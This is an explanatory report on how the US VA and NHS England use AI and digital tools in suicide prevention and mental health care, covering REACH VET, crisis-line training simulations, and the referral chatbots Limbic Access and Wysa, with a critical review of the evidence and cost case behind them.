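In the funding law for fiscal year 2026, Congress urged the VA to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention and provided $698 million for prevention programmes as a whole. Some members also want to specify what goes into the model. In September 2024 Jon Tester, who then chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would have required REACH VET to include risk factors weighted for women. Section 302 of the BRAVE Act of 2025 would revive that requirement. Version 2.0 already includes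 the two factors that campaigners most wanted, but a law would stop the VA from dropping them later.

Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the BRAVE Act in February 2025, and it went to committee the same day. As of June 2026 it had not left committee, according to wtfvote.us' *BRAVE Act of 2025*. Representative Jason Crow introduced a House version in November 2025, which reached the Subcommittee on Health that December, according to wtfvote.us. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

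## The VA's AI inventory and its crisis line training tools

REACH VET is one entry in a public list of the VA's AI. Federal agencies must publish such an inventory every year, and the VA released its 2025 edition at the end of January 2026. It has 367 entries, up from 227 in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The headline of Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, suggests that all of them are running, but most are not. The news site MeriTalk gives the numbers by stage:

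- 138 in use
- 21 in pilots
- 136 in development or acquisition
- 72 retired since the 2024 inventory

The VA had 130 uses running in 2024, so almost all the growth consists of pilots, plans and retired entries.

Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Oliverio counts the mental health tools separately, or says how many tools the VA built and how many it bought. The closest figure comes from Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025), which reports that four of the 227 entries for 2024 dealt entirely or mostly with veterans at higher risk of self-harm. REACH VET, which the VA built, is the best known of the suicide prevention tools, and others are at different stages.

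VSignals, the VA's customer survey system, uses language models to look for signs of crisis in veterans' answers and alert staff, who can offer help with suicidal thoughts or homelessness. John Boerstler, the VA's chief experience officer until 2024, said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) that these alerts had saved around 5,000 lives. That is almost as many as the number of veterans who die by suicide in a year, and the figure has no stated method or comparison group. It may be closer to the number of people staff contacted because of the alerts.

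In 2024 the VA was also developing software to search clinicians' notes for patients who have both access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder. About 85% of people who attempt suicide with a gun die. The VA had considered asking every patient about guns but thought the question might worry them, so the software relies on what patients have already volunteered. A mental health clinician would read the notes that triggered each alert and might then suggest that the patient leave the gun with a friend or relative.

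A newer project, still in development, would analyse Veterans Crisis Line calls, including what callers say and how they sound. The VA wants it to identify imminent suicide risk and assess how well responders' interventions work.

### What an entry discloses

The VA labels 215 of its 367 entries high-impact. That is nearly half of the 445 high-impact entries across the federal government, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data. The Department of Health and Human Services, with 447 entries, labels only two high-impact. The VA treats millions of patients directly, which probably explains part of the difference, but agencies also label their own entries and may interpret the label differently. In 2024, under the previous administration's similar labels, the VA put all its suicide prevention tools in the stricter category.

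For a high-impact tool in use, the entry records whether the VA has completed the minimum practices. Some entries also describe risks, and several for health care tools include the risk that an inaccurate output could affect care if nobody corrects it.

The inventory reports test results much less consistently. The VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that helps claims staff complete forms about toxic exposure, and estimates that it has saved 54,581 hours of work. Other entries give only a basic description of the tool's purpose and safeguards. A veteran could learn that the VA had tested a tool without learning how often it was wrong. For REACH VET, the useful figures on missed cases and false alarms come from journal articles. The inventory also gives no reasons for the 72 retirements, so outsiders can't tell a tool that failed from one that lost its funding.

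GAO officials told Military Times that oversight requires a paper trail an independent party can follow: "Show me, don't just tell me." They also want agencies to set error thresholds in advance, so it is clear when a tool should be corrected or retired.

The list is least informative about general-purpose software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies group commercial off-the-shelf products together because listing every instance would be impractical. More than 50,000 VA staff use such products, including Microsoft Copilot Chat and Grammarly. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the VA did not identify Copilot Chat or VA GPT, its internal chat tool, as needing the minimum practices.

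### The April 2026 deadline

The VA had reason to expect trouble meeting the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. Seven months earlier, GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that the department had identified difficulty complying with federal AI policy as one of its challenges.

The VA says it met the deadline. It uploaded a new version of the inventory with nine compliance fields filled in for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA also moved four other high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which exempted them from the requirements. FedScoop reported no waivers at the VA and found that few agencies had used one.

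This is better than the record of several other departments, some of which had posted no update. But a completed field in the inventory does not prove that the VA carried out the practice it describes. NASA also told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was unfinished. The VA's four withdrawals are some evidence that the deadline had an effect, since the VA otherwise had little reason to reclassify tools it was already using.

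The department also has some freedom in how strictly it interprets the rules. According to U.S. Medicine, one VA AI leader told the inspector general that the department took OMB's guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

### Mission Daybreak

The VA also pays outside suppliers to develop suicide prevention tools. In 2022 it launched Mission Daybreak, a $20 million prize competition that drew more than 1,300 submissions. Luminary Labs designed and ran the competition under a contract with another firm, according to the consultancy's *Mission Daybreak awards $11.5 million to Phase 2 winners*. Mission Daybreak divided the prize money as follows.

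| Phase | Award | Teams | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finalist | 30 | $250,000 | $7.5 million |
| 1 | Promise Award | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 2 | First place | 2 | $3 million | $6 million |
| 2 | Second place | 3 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 2 | Third place | 5 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

Entrants first submitted a concept paper. Mission Daybreak's *Amazon and Microsoft to support the Phase 2 virtual accelerator* lists its six topics, which included an "evidence framework", the effect on veterans and a plan for implementation. Expert reviewers and a panel of judges gave each entry one to five points on each of six criteria, including how well the idea reflected veterans' experience, how it would reduce suicides and how far it went beyond established methods. The 30 finalists then spent eight weeks in an online programme with mentors and data that the VA did not give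 to other entrants, and presented their work in November 2022.

The VA told entrants that the quality and potential of an idea mattered more than its maturity, so a team could win without showing that its product helped anyone. This is reasonable for a prize meant to find new ideas, but winning is weak evidence that a tool works.

The VA asked for more in the next round of funding, a contract programme that accepted concept papers from July 2024 to September 2026. Mission Daybreak's *What is the Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Suicide Prevention?* describes the steps:

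1. The supplier submits a three-page concept paper.
2. If VA experts like it, they invite a technical proposal of up to 30 pages.
3. The supplier has up to 12 months to build a working prototype that shows clear benefits over existing options.
4. The VA may then pay for a field test of up to another 12 months, in a VA medical centre or with a community partner.

A year-long pilot can show whether veterans use a tool and whether staff respond to its alerts, but it is very unlikely to show whether the tool prevents suicides, because even the national REACH VET evaluation was too small to do that.

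By January 2026 the VA had received more than 260 concepts and funded seven pilots, according to the American Legion's *VA’s Mission Daybreak shares three pilot programs helping to reduce veteran suicide* (2026). These figures probably refer to the contract programme, since the prize alone drew five times as many entries. One pilot, Early Alert, texts veterans about once a week to ask how they are and connects those in distress with help. It started in September 2025 and had more than 3,000 users four months later. Veterans can join without being enrolled with the VA, so it can reach people REACH VET cannot. Two other pilots, Cabana and Televeda, offer anonymous peer support groups and talking circles for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans.

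Other products have moved more slowly. Vara Safety, which is developing a gun safe with electronic controls, was still turning its concept into a product in 2024 and had only recently found a partner to build the app, according to Mission Daybreak's *2024 State of Innovation Report*.

### Simulated callers for the Veterans Crisis Line

ReflexAI, which makes training simulations for crisis lines, launched publicly in September 2022 and announced the same day that it was a finalist in the Mission Daybreak prize competition, according to ReflexAI (2022). It won a second-place award in January 2023, which brought its prize money to $1.25 million. It began working with the VA's crisis line in September 2023, and in May 2024 a full group of new responders trained with its software for the first time, according to Mission Daybreak's *ReflexAI*.

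The crisis line answers veterans and their families by phone, chat and text at all hours. GAO counted about 3.8 million contacts from fiscal year 2021 through 2024, and the number rose each year. New responders need practice before they take real calls, and role-play with a human trainer is hard to provide for hundreds of people.

ReflexAI's software uses generative AI to play a veteran in crisis. The 2024 version had eight characters with their own histories and motives, and the company refined them with crisis line staff, according to a bulletin from the VHA Innovation Ecosystem. Trainees exchange messages with a character, whose replies depend on what they write, and receive feedback as soon as the session ends. A VA procurement notice, reproduced in FORUM's *VA RFI*, lists the skills the simulations should cover, including asking open-ended questions and building trust in other ways,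 assessing risk, discussing how to keep guns and other lethal means out of reach, and sending emergency services. The VA also wanted simulations of entire calls with several possible endings.

There is little evidence that this training works. In early pilots, crisis line leaders and trainers rated the tools highly for realism and for their effect on skills, but these were opinions. The VA's one published performance figure is that responders improved by 40% "in certain critical areas", such as assessing risk, during the first round of training. The VA did not say how many responders took part, and it did not compare them with a group trained in the usual way. It also measured the improvement within the simulations. People tend to get better at any exercise they repeat, so the result does not show that the responders handled real callers better.

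Trainees practised by typing, at least in 2024, whereas every responder answers the phone and only some also handle chats and texts, according to GAO. Skills such as asking directly about suicide probably carry over to phone calls, but listening for hesitation in a caller's voice is harder to practise in writing.

ReflexAI (2025) reports a somewhat more informative result from a crisis line outside the VA. Staff who used the simulations heavily improved by 17% on a measure of how closely they followed clinical standards, compared with 5% among moderate users. But the company was evaluating its own product, and keener staff may practise more and improve faster. A stronger test would randomly assign trainees to the software or ordinary role-play and have assessors score their real calls without knowing who had received which training.

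The VA's minimum practices for high-impact AI may not apply to this software. A simulated caller isn't used to make decisions about patients, so the software is probably not high-impact unless supervisors rely on its scores to decide who is ready to take calls.

### Why the VA keeps AI out of crisis conversations

The VA says AI should support the people who help veterans in crisis, not replace them. The VHA bulletin described the simulations as "low-risk, high-reward" and specified that ReflexAI would neither talk to veterans or their families nor replace responders. A supervisor can correct any bad habit a trainee learns from an unrealistic simulated caller, but there may be no chance to correct a chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal veteran.

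At a House hearing in September 2025, Representative Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees VA technology, asked officials to commit to never using AI as a substitute for crisis intervention. Evan Carey, acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, replied, "We do not currently have any plans that I'm aware of." He was describing the VA's intentions at the time, not making the commitment. Budzinski supports using AI to identify veterans at risk and get them to the right staff, but told Nextgov/FCW that technology cannot replace treatment for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

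Veterans' groups broadly agree with that position. An American Legion official told Nextgov/FCW that the group's members are hesitant about AI in general and would not be comfortable removing people from mental health care. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Military Times, "AI needs to be a tool, not an employee." Macinkowicz also wants the VA to recheck its tools one month, six months and a year after deployment.

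The VA's position still leaves a good deal to software. VSignals helps determine which survey answers staff treat as urgent, and staff may never see the warning signs it misses. The VA also classes its public chatbot on VA.gov as high-impact. The chatbot is meant to help veterans find information and complete tasks, but a veteran in crisis could type into it at any hour, so the VA needs to know that it will direct that person to the crisis line.

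## Limbic Access and Wysa, chatbots that take NHS therapy referrals

Many NHS Talking Therapies services in England use chatbots to take referrals, so a person with suicidal thoughts may describe them to a chatbot before speaking to anyone. The VA, by contrast, does not let AI talk to veterans on its crisis line. NICE has assessed two of the referral chatbots, Limbic Access (made by Limbic) and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant (made by Wysa). About 40% of Talking Therapies services use Limbic Access, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*.

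On 24 July 2025 NICE published guidance that allows services to use both chatbots while more evidence is collected. The guidance, first numbered HTE30 and now HTG756, was produced under the process then called early value assessment. Under the conditions in NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), services can offer the chatbots as an option to people aged 16 and over, but only if the planned evidence collection is going ahead and the product has regulatory approval, including DTAC.

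### What the chatbots ask and what the therapist receives

A person who joins Talking Therapies normally has an assessment of 45 to 60 minutes, often by phone, before treatment. Clinicians spend part of that time collecting personal details and answers to standard questionnaires. The chatbots collect this information beforehand.

NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), which include a review by external assessors at the University of Liverpool, describe how the two chatbots work. Both start by asking for contact details, age, GP practice and demographic information. Both also use the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how far a person's problems interfere with daily life.

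Limbic Access asks all its questions in one conversation, which takes about 9 minutes, or 11 for people with physical disabilities. People can skip the clinical questions and still submit a referral. Wysa sends the personal details to the service first, and asks the clinical questions only if the service accepts the referral. Its chatbot also offers mindfulness exercises during the referral, and afterwards people can use the company's self-help app for a year. NICE left the app out of this assessment.

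Both products put the answers directly into the patient's electronic record. Limbic's report for the therapist contains:

- tags that help the service set priorities, such as "veteran" or "high risk"
- the person's risk level and the answers behind it
- possible diagnoses, with the reason for each
- questionnaire scores
- medical and social history, including medication, employment, and drug and alcohol use

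Wysa provides a summary and flags people according to criteria that each service sets. The therapist still carries out the assessment and decides on treatment.

### Fixed questions and predicted diagnoses

Much of this work needs no AI. A program can follow fixed rules, which staff can verify, to check someone's age, match their GP to the area a service covers and add up a questionnaire score. Until January 2023, Limbic Access was a class I device that used no machine learning and asked pre-set questions in the form of a conversation.

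The current version, a class IIa device, includes a model that uses the referral answers to estimate the probability of each of eight types of condition. The chatbot then presents the questionnaires designed for the two most likely types, such as one for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the therapist sees the scores alongside the suggested diagnoses.

Limbic says the model is about 93% accurate, but it counts a prediction as correct if the actual diagnosis is either of the model's top two. Depression and generalised anxiety are very common in these services, so a program that always named those two would probably be right fairly often. Limbic also told NICE that the model agreed with the final diagnosis for 93.7% of 773 patients, while clinicians' first assessments agreed for 85.1%. If the model was also allowed two predictions in that test and the clinicians only one, the comparison was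 unfair to the clinicians.

A therapist might also accept a wrong suggestion. Limbic tested this by showing 40 clinicians 40 example referrals, with and without the extra questionnaire the model chose. Clinicians' accuracy in naming the main problem rose by 9.1 percentage points when the model chose the right questionnaire and fell by 2.2 points when it chose the wrong one, though the fall was not statistically significant. Limbic concluded that wrong choices did not bias clinicians, but the test was too small to rule out a fall of 5 points.

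NICE did not assess this predictive feature, the most complex part of Limbic Access. The national manual for Talking Therapies requires a clinician to complete a full assessment before anyone assigns a diagnostic label, so NICE considered the products only as ways of collecting information.

Wysa's chatbot does not predict diagnoses. It is a class I device, so the company certifies it itself, whereas an outside body examined Limbic Access. Self-certification can go wrong. Psyomics registered a similar product, Censeo Digital, as class I, although it rated how likely people were to have each of 15 conditions. According to NICE, the MHRA decided in January 2025 that this class was wrong and that the product's clinical evaluation did not adequately demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Psyomics already had contracts with four NHS organisations, though none was using Censeo for Talking Therapies.

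### When someone reports suicidal thoughts

Both chatbots ask about suicide through the PHQ-9, whose ninth question covers thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Limbic Access also searches what people type for words and phrases linked to risk, and records whether they say they can keep themselves safe. It alerts clinical staff, and its report shows them the PHQ-9 answer and the exact words it detected.

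Wysa's chatbot searches typed answers for signs of self-harm or domestic violence. It uses fixed rules to match known phrases and language-processing techniques that can pick up other wordings. A clinician reviews each case.

After an alert, a health professional should contact the person to make sure they are safe, and may direct them to a crisis service. How quickly this happens depends on the service. In some, a clinician checks every referral for risk. In others, an administrator checks them and passes on anything worrying. Others leave the risk assessment until the first appointment, which could mean a long wait. In a NICE survey, 37% of the 433 respondents had waited more than three months for an assessment.

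The software can also miss people, since most of the VA patients who died by suicide had screened negative on the same PHQ-9 question. Searching the typed answers may catch some people who play down suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, but not those who write nothing about them. One expert NICE consulted was concerned about how the AI handles risky statements. NICE's list of outcomes for the assessment did not include how often either chatbot misses a person at risk or raises a false alarm. A service would need those figures to decide how far to rely on the alerts.

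### How one trust vetted its chatbot

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using an AI Chatbot to ease staff shortages and improve patient care* describes how one unnamed NHS trust chose a chatbot for its talking therapies team. The team had too few staff, and clinicians were spending first appointments on fact-finding. They heard about chatbots from neighbouring trusts and found one they liked. The trust's digital team then ran its usual checks:

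1. The clinicians submit a request, and the digital team checks whether the trust already has something that does the job. It often does. The project manager said that staff sometimes "have had it for years".
2. The clinicians explain in a questionnaire why they need the product and how they will use it.
3. The supplier answers a second questionnaire and provides its DTAC form, any device certificate and its safety documents. If a supplier does not want to fill in the DTAC form, the trust loses interest.
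4. The project manager checks independently whether the product is a medical device, and asks which updates the supplier is planning, since an update can change a product's status.
5. The clinicians complete a data protection assessment, and two groups of senior digital staff make the final decision.

These checks would probably have caught a product in the wrong device class, but they were less thorough on whether the chatbot helps patients. The project manager reviewed the developer's own evidence, and the clinicians relied on what other trusts told them. The account mentions the manufacturer's safety case but not the one that the DCB0160 standard requires from the trust.

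### The evidence behind the guidance

NICE's *Committee discussion* lists ten sources of evidence for Limbic Access:

- two large peer-reviewed studies
- a validation study
- two evaluations by the company
- a survey of therapists
- an analysis of users' feedback
- a study of how Limbic trained its model
- two sets of answers to questions from NICE and its assessors

The sources for Wysa were three sets of answers from the company, with no published research and no comparison group. Most of the Limbic sources also lacked a comparison group.

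The committee considered the quality of the evidence "broadly comparable" for the two products, because most of it came from the companies or from authors with links to them. This seems generous to Wysa. Limbic Access's two published studies with comparison groups are better evidence than none, even if company staff wrote them, and NICE's external assessors considered the case for Limbic Access more robust.

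#### Referrals from minority groups

The first peer-reviewed study, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024), compared about 129,400 referrals to 28 Talking Therapies services before and after some of them introduced Limbic Access. The others used online forms. NICE gives the change in referrals for each group.

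| People referred | Services with Limbic Access | Services without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Up 15% | Up 6% |
| Asian people | Up 39% | Up 8% |
| Black people | Up 40% | Up 4% |
| Non-binary people | Up 179% | Down 5% |

On these figures, a service that had been getting 100 referrals a year from Black people would get 140 with the chatbot and 104 without it. The larger increase matters because people from minority ethnic backgrounds are less likely to use Talking Therapies and wait longer when they do. The figure for non-binary people is the least certain because the group is small, so a few extra referrals change the percentage a lot.

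The comparison services strengthen the study because they remove the effect of national trends. Services also started using the chatbot at different times, which reduces the effect of the seasons. Habicht and colleagues repeated the analysis with services matched on waiting times, recovery rates and the mix of people referred. But they could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other changes a service made at the same time. A trust that launches a chatbot may also advertise it or improve its website, and either could bring in more people.

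Users' comments suggest why a chatbot might attract people who would not have phoned. Habicht and colleagues analysed 42,332 comments and found that about 9% welcomed not having to talk to a human, compared with 12.4% among gender minorities. Asian and Black users were more likely than white users to write that the process had made them realise they needed help (15.2% against 10%). The comments averaged only 51 characters and came from people who had used the chatbot, so those it put off are largely missing.

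More referrals do not necessarily lead to more treatment. Limbic gave NICE's assessors unpublished figures from four services. Of the people who used the chatbot, 63% attended an assessment and 37% started treatment, compared with 49% and 28% of those referred in other ways. But people who refer themselves online may be more motivated than people whose GP refers them, so the chatbot may not have caused the difference.

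Waits could also grow if a service gets more referrals but no more therapists. Two of the five experts who answered the assessors' questionnaire disagreed that the chatbots shorten the wait for an assessment.

#### Minutes saved per assessment

The second study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), used records from nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health, between November 2021 and August 2022. Assessments took an average of 41.6 minutes for 21,568 people who had used Limbic Access and 54.4 minutes for 43,294 people referred in other ways. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 12.7 minutes.

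People who used the chatbot had slightly milder problems, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for severity. They could not adjust for differences in how staff ran assessments. Within the Limbic group, assessments took 40.6 minutes for people who had answered the clinical questions and 52.8 minutes for those who had skipped them. This supports the idea that the answers save time, but only about 3% had skipped the questions, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

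Limbic attributes 8.5 of the 12.7 minutes saved to collecting information in advance and 4.2 to its machine learning model, which it says helps clinicians prepare. The second figure does not fit the study, whose data end in August 2022, five months before Limbic added machine learning. NICE confirms that both peer-reviewed studies tested the older version. They are therefore evidence for a well-designed questionnaire delivered as a chat, and do not show whether the model adds any benefit. NICE's assessors also thought that ordinary online forms linked to patient records appeared to offer many of the same benefits.

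The net saving is smaller than 12.7 minutes if clinicians spend longer reading before the appointment. In Limbic's data from 38 clinicians, reading the report took just under two minutes, though it is unclear whether they read it before or during the assessment. One expert estimated that reviewing a referral takes five minutes with Limbic Access and three without.

Wysa claims a larger saving, 16 to 21 minutes, on much weaker evidence. The figure comes from the company's answers to NICE, with no published study and no comparison group, and Wysa did not explain why assessments would be shorter. Wysa also told NICE that time saved is not always a fair measure of such a product. One service booked 30-minute appointments instead of 60-minute ones for 91% of people who had answered all the clinical questions. Those are scheduled lengths, and some patients may have needed a longer or second appointment.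 An expert with experience of Wysa's chatbot estimated that it saved no time.

It is unclear in both cases how a service would use the time. Clinical experts told the NICE committee that they would keep appointments the same length and spend the minutes on better conversations with patients, which could improve care but would not save money.

Limbic and these studies' authors both had an interest in good results. Most of them were affiliated with the company, according to NICE. The lead authors, Rollwage and Habicht, also each registered a later study that Limbic sponsors.

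### What a fee of £6.59 has to achieve

Both companies charge the NHS for each referral through the chatbot, and the price per referral is lower for services with more referrals. NICE gives that price, including VAT, as £4.20 to £6.59 for Limbic Access and £1.39 to £3.90 for Wysa. Wysa also charges each service a set-up fee of £9,150 before VAT.

NICE's assessors estimated that an average service receives 11,801 referrals a year, and that 4,834 to 7,435 of them would come through a chatbot. At the listed prices, Limbic Access would cost that service about £32,000 to £45,000 a year. The company earns the same fee whether or not a referral leads to treatment, so a service that receives many unsuitable referrals pays the fees for them and also has to do the extra work they create.

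The assessors did not have enough evidence to estimate the chatbots' effect on health. They asked instead how large the effect would have to be to justify the price. They assumed that the NHS is willing to pay £20,000 for one QALY and that the chatbot saves no staff time. The required gain per referral is the fee divided by £20,000:

£6.59 ÷ £20,000 = 0.00033 QALYs

£4.20 ÷ £20,000 = 0.00021 QALYs

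NICE rounds the higher figure to 0.0003, or about three hours of life in full health. The chatbot could achieve this by raising a person's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for about 29 hours. One user in 150 gaining 0.05 QALYs would also be enough, even if nobody else gained anything.

The assessors made a similar calculation for time. The NHS spends £186 on an assessment, which is £3.10 a minute if it lasts an hour. Limbic's highest fee then pays for itself if the chatbot saves:

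£6.59 ÷ £3.10 = 2.1 minutes

This calculation assumes that every referral leads to an assessment. If only 63% do, as in Limbic's four services, the saving has to be about 3.4 minutes per assessment. That is still far below the 12.7 minutes in the published study.

The assessors thought the extra costs of training, promotion and safety work were minor, but clinical experts told the committee that safety assurance can be expensive. At an average service, £10,000 of safety work would add about £1.30 to £2.10 per referral in the first year, so the required benefit would still be small.

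NICE found that the chatbots are cheap enough that a gain of 0.0003 QALYs would make them worth buying. Almost any product at this price, including an ordinary web form, would face the same low threshold. The calculation includes no measurement of what the chatbots do for patients, so it is not evidence that they produce that gain.

The required gain is also a net figure, so any harm counts against it. Suppose the chatbot missed a warning sign that a clinician would have noticed, and a person died who would otherwise have had 20 more QALYs. That death would cancel a gain of 0.00033 QALYs for each of about 60,000 other users. A small average benefit is reassuring only if serious errors are extremely rare, and the studies did not measure how often those errors happen.

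### The dispute over turning people away

Clinical experts told the NICE committee that they objected to using the chatbots to screen people out, because turning someone away without a formal clinical assessment is inconsistent with the Talking Therapies manual. They wanted the chatbots to be used mainly to collect information about risk for clinicians to use. The companies replied that their products do not automatically exclude anyone.

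The committee's own papers suggest that reply needs qualifying. Wysa's chatbot immediately directs people elsewhere if they are outside the service's age range or their GP is outside its area. Limbic Access can redirect people for the same reasons or because of "risk/crisis", according to NICE. One expert reported that 664 of 3,301 referrals (20%) had been "signposted at the front door" since a chatbot went live, and counted this as a benefit because no clinician had to read them.

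The companies may mean that each service sets the rules, or that people can still refer themselves in another way. The reason for redirecting someone also matters. Redirecting a person whose GP is outside the service's area saves everyone time. But deciding whether someone is too unwell for Talking Therapies is the clinical judgement the experts did not want software to make. Someone who has just described a crisis may also be the least able to start again with another service.

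The committee nevertheless concluded that the chatbots are low risk to use while more evidence is collected. It gave several reasons:

- The chatbots are optional, and people can still refer themselves in other ways.
- Users report high levels of satisfaction.
- The chatbots gather information for a health professional and do not make clinical judgements independently.

One clinical expert added that companies are responsible for managing clinical risk by meeting the NHS's digital safety standards. Each service also has to assess the risks in its own setting.

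The first reason is weaker in practice than on paper. In a NICE public survey, only 9% of those asked about digital tools said they had been offered an alternative, while 49% said they had not and 42% were unsure. Most of them had used products other than Limbic Access or Wysa, so the figures describe usual practice across Talking Therapies. They still suggest that patients may not know about an alternative even when one exists.

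In one analysis of feedback from 17,931 users of Limbic Access, 94.3% found the process helpful and 0.8% (about 140 people) found it unhelpful, saying that they needed a person immediately. Most of the feedback came from people who had completed a referral, so it includes little about those who gave up or were sent elsewhere. The committee noted the lack of evidence about people who could not access the service or were referred on.

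The third reason is the most persuasive. As long as clinicians assess every eligible person, they can correct a wrong score or a misleading summary before treatment starts. This does not protect people whom the chatbot redirects, or those who come to harm while waiting for the assessment. "Low risk" seems a reasonable description of the questionnaire, but less so of automatic redirection or the suicide alerts.

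### What the evidence plan must deliver

The NICE committee named five gaps in the evidence, which the three-year plan is meant to fill. The external assessors had suggested measures for most of them.

| Gap | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Quality of the information and of the assessment | How well diagnoses after a chatbot referral, and after an ordinary one, match a "gold standard" assessment |
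| Acceptability | How many people complete a referral, and whether clinicians find the product useful |
| Workload | Total staff time, including the time spent reading the chatbot's report |
| Users' experience | Ease of use, clarity, comfort and privacy |
| Cost | Training, promotion and digital safety work |

The first gap is the hardest to fill because the experts could not agree on what counts as an accurate or high-quality assessment. The assessors suggested that specialists first agree on a definition. Completion rates also need a common definition. Wysa reports that 91% of people finish entering their personal details when its chatbot is the only online option, compared with 69% to 73% when a service also offers an ordinary form.

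The assessors recommended randomly assigning whole services to use a chatbot or not. If that was impractical, they would accept a before-and-after comparison with matched services, like the one by Habicht and colleagues. A randomised trial would address the main weakness of the existing studies, which is that people who choose the chatbot differ from those who don't.

The companies already had four studies under way when NICE made its assessment, but none matched that design:

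- A randomised trial of Limbic Access, with 5,030 participants, compares the current version with the older one. It can show whether the prediction model helps, but not whether either version is better than an ordinary form.
- An observational study at Mind Matters, a Talking Therapies service in Surrey, makes the same comparison.
- A larger observational study, with a target of 300,000 participants, compares Limbic Access with other ways of self-referring. It was due to end in December 2025.
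- A randomised trial of Wysa's products has a target of 100 participants and was due to end in July 2025. It may detect a large difference in the length of assessments, but it is far too small to detect rare harms.

The committee's five gaps do not include the accuracy of the suicide alerts or what happens to people the chatbots redirect. Services could collect some of this information themselves by comparing the chatbots' risk flags with what clinicians find at the assessment, and by contacting a sample of the redirected people to find out whether they got help.

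## Digital therapy programmes and the evidence NICE asks of treatment

The referral chatbots collect information and leave treatment to a therapist. Digitally enabled therapies deliver much of the treatment themselves, so a buyer needs to know both whether patients recover and whether staff save time. In May 2023 NICE recommended eight of these programmes for adults with depression or anxiety disorders, on condition that the companies collected more evidence. NICE announced them as nine treatments in *Nine treatment options to be made available for adults with depression*, because it appears to have counted Beating the Blues once for depression and once for anxiety.

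### How a programme works

A clinician first assesses the patient, identifies the main problem and decides whether a digital programme is safe and suitable. The patient then works through online modules of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The programme for social anxiety, iCT-SAD, includes case examples, video feedback, attention training and behavioural experiments, in which patients test their fears in real situations.

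A member of staff supports the patient throughout. For milder problems this is usually a psychological wellbeing practitioner, trained in brief, guided treatments. For conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) it is a high-intensity therapist. The staff member reviews the patient's progress and symptom scores, and contacts the patient if they get worse or stop logging in. If the programme isn't helping, the staff member should offer more support or a different treatment. Clinical experts told NICE that people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, are better suited to therapies with more therapist involvement.

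Most of these programmes are structured courses, not AI products. NICE mentions AI or machine learning for only two of the programmes it assessed, Wysa and Iona Mind, and it restricted both to research. Some of the others still adapt to the patient. In Spring, for example, the patient's answers determine the feedback on each activity.

| Programme | Condition | AI in NICE's description | NICE's 2023 recommendation | NHS England's later assessment |
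|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space from Depression | Depression | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant |
| Beating the Blues | Depression, anxiety | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant (depression) |
| Deprexis | Depression | No | Use while collecting evidence | Not compliant |
| Space from Anxiety | Generalised anxiety | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant |
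| iCT-SAD | Social anxiety | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant with a high-intensity therapist |
| iCT-PTSD | PTSD | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant with a high-intensity therapist |
| Spring | PTSD | No | Use while collecting evidence | Fully compliant with a high-intensity therapist, once crisis information is in place |
| Perspectives | Body dysmorphic disorder | No | Use while collecting evidence | Not compliant |
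| Wysa | Depression, anxiety | Yes | Research only | Partially compliant (generalised anxiety) |
| Iona Mind | Depression, anxiety | Yes | Research only | None listed |

### The second assessment, by NHS England

Before a service could start using a product, the product needed DTAC approval and a separate assessment by NHS England, as well as NICE's recommendation. NHS England's *Digitally enabled therapies assessment criteria* describes the separate assessment. Two clinicians with expertise in the relevant treatment try out the programme and compare its content with the treatment protocols that NHS Talking Therapies staff learn, which come from the trials behind NICE's treatment guidelines. The clinicians write a report, and a panel reviews their decision.

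A product can fail this comparison even if it works. NHS England accepted the evidence that Deprexis was effective but rejected the product because a substantial part of its content did not follow the protocols. Minddistrict's programme for generalised anxiety failed partly because it combined elements of different treatment models and left out some recommended techniques. The company behind Space from Anxiety had to remove material about other anxiety disorders and add missing elements before its programme passed.

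NICE recommended Perspectives for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, but made the recommendation conditional on NHS England's assessment. NHS England then found that Perspectives offers a low-intensity treatment, which NICE's own guidelines do not recommend for the disorder. Talking Therapies services should therefore not currently use it as a routine treatment.

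"Fully compliant" also has two meanings. NHS England normally requires evidence that a programme is effective, works at least as well as the non-digital equivalent and does not cause harm. But it did not apply these tests to Space from Anxiety, iCT-SAD, iCT-PTSD or Spring, because NICE had already recommended them for use while their companies collected more evidence. For those four, full compliance means that their content is right. NICE had judged their evidence promising, but neither NICE nor NHS England has yet confirmed that they work as well as ordinary treatment.

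### Space from Depression and Wysa

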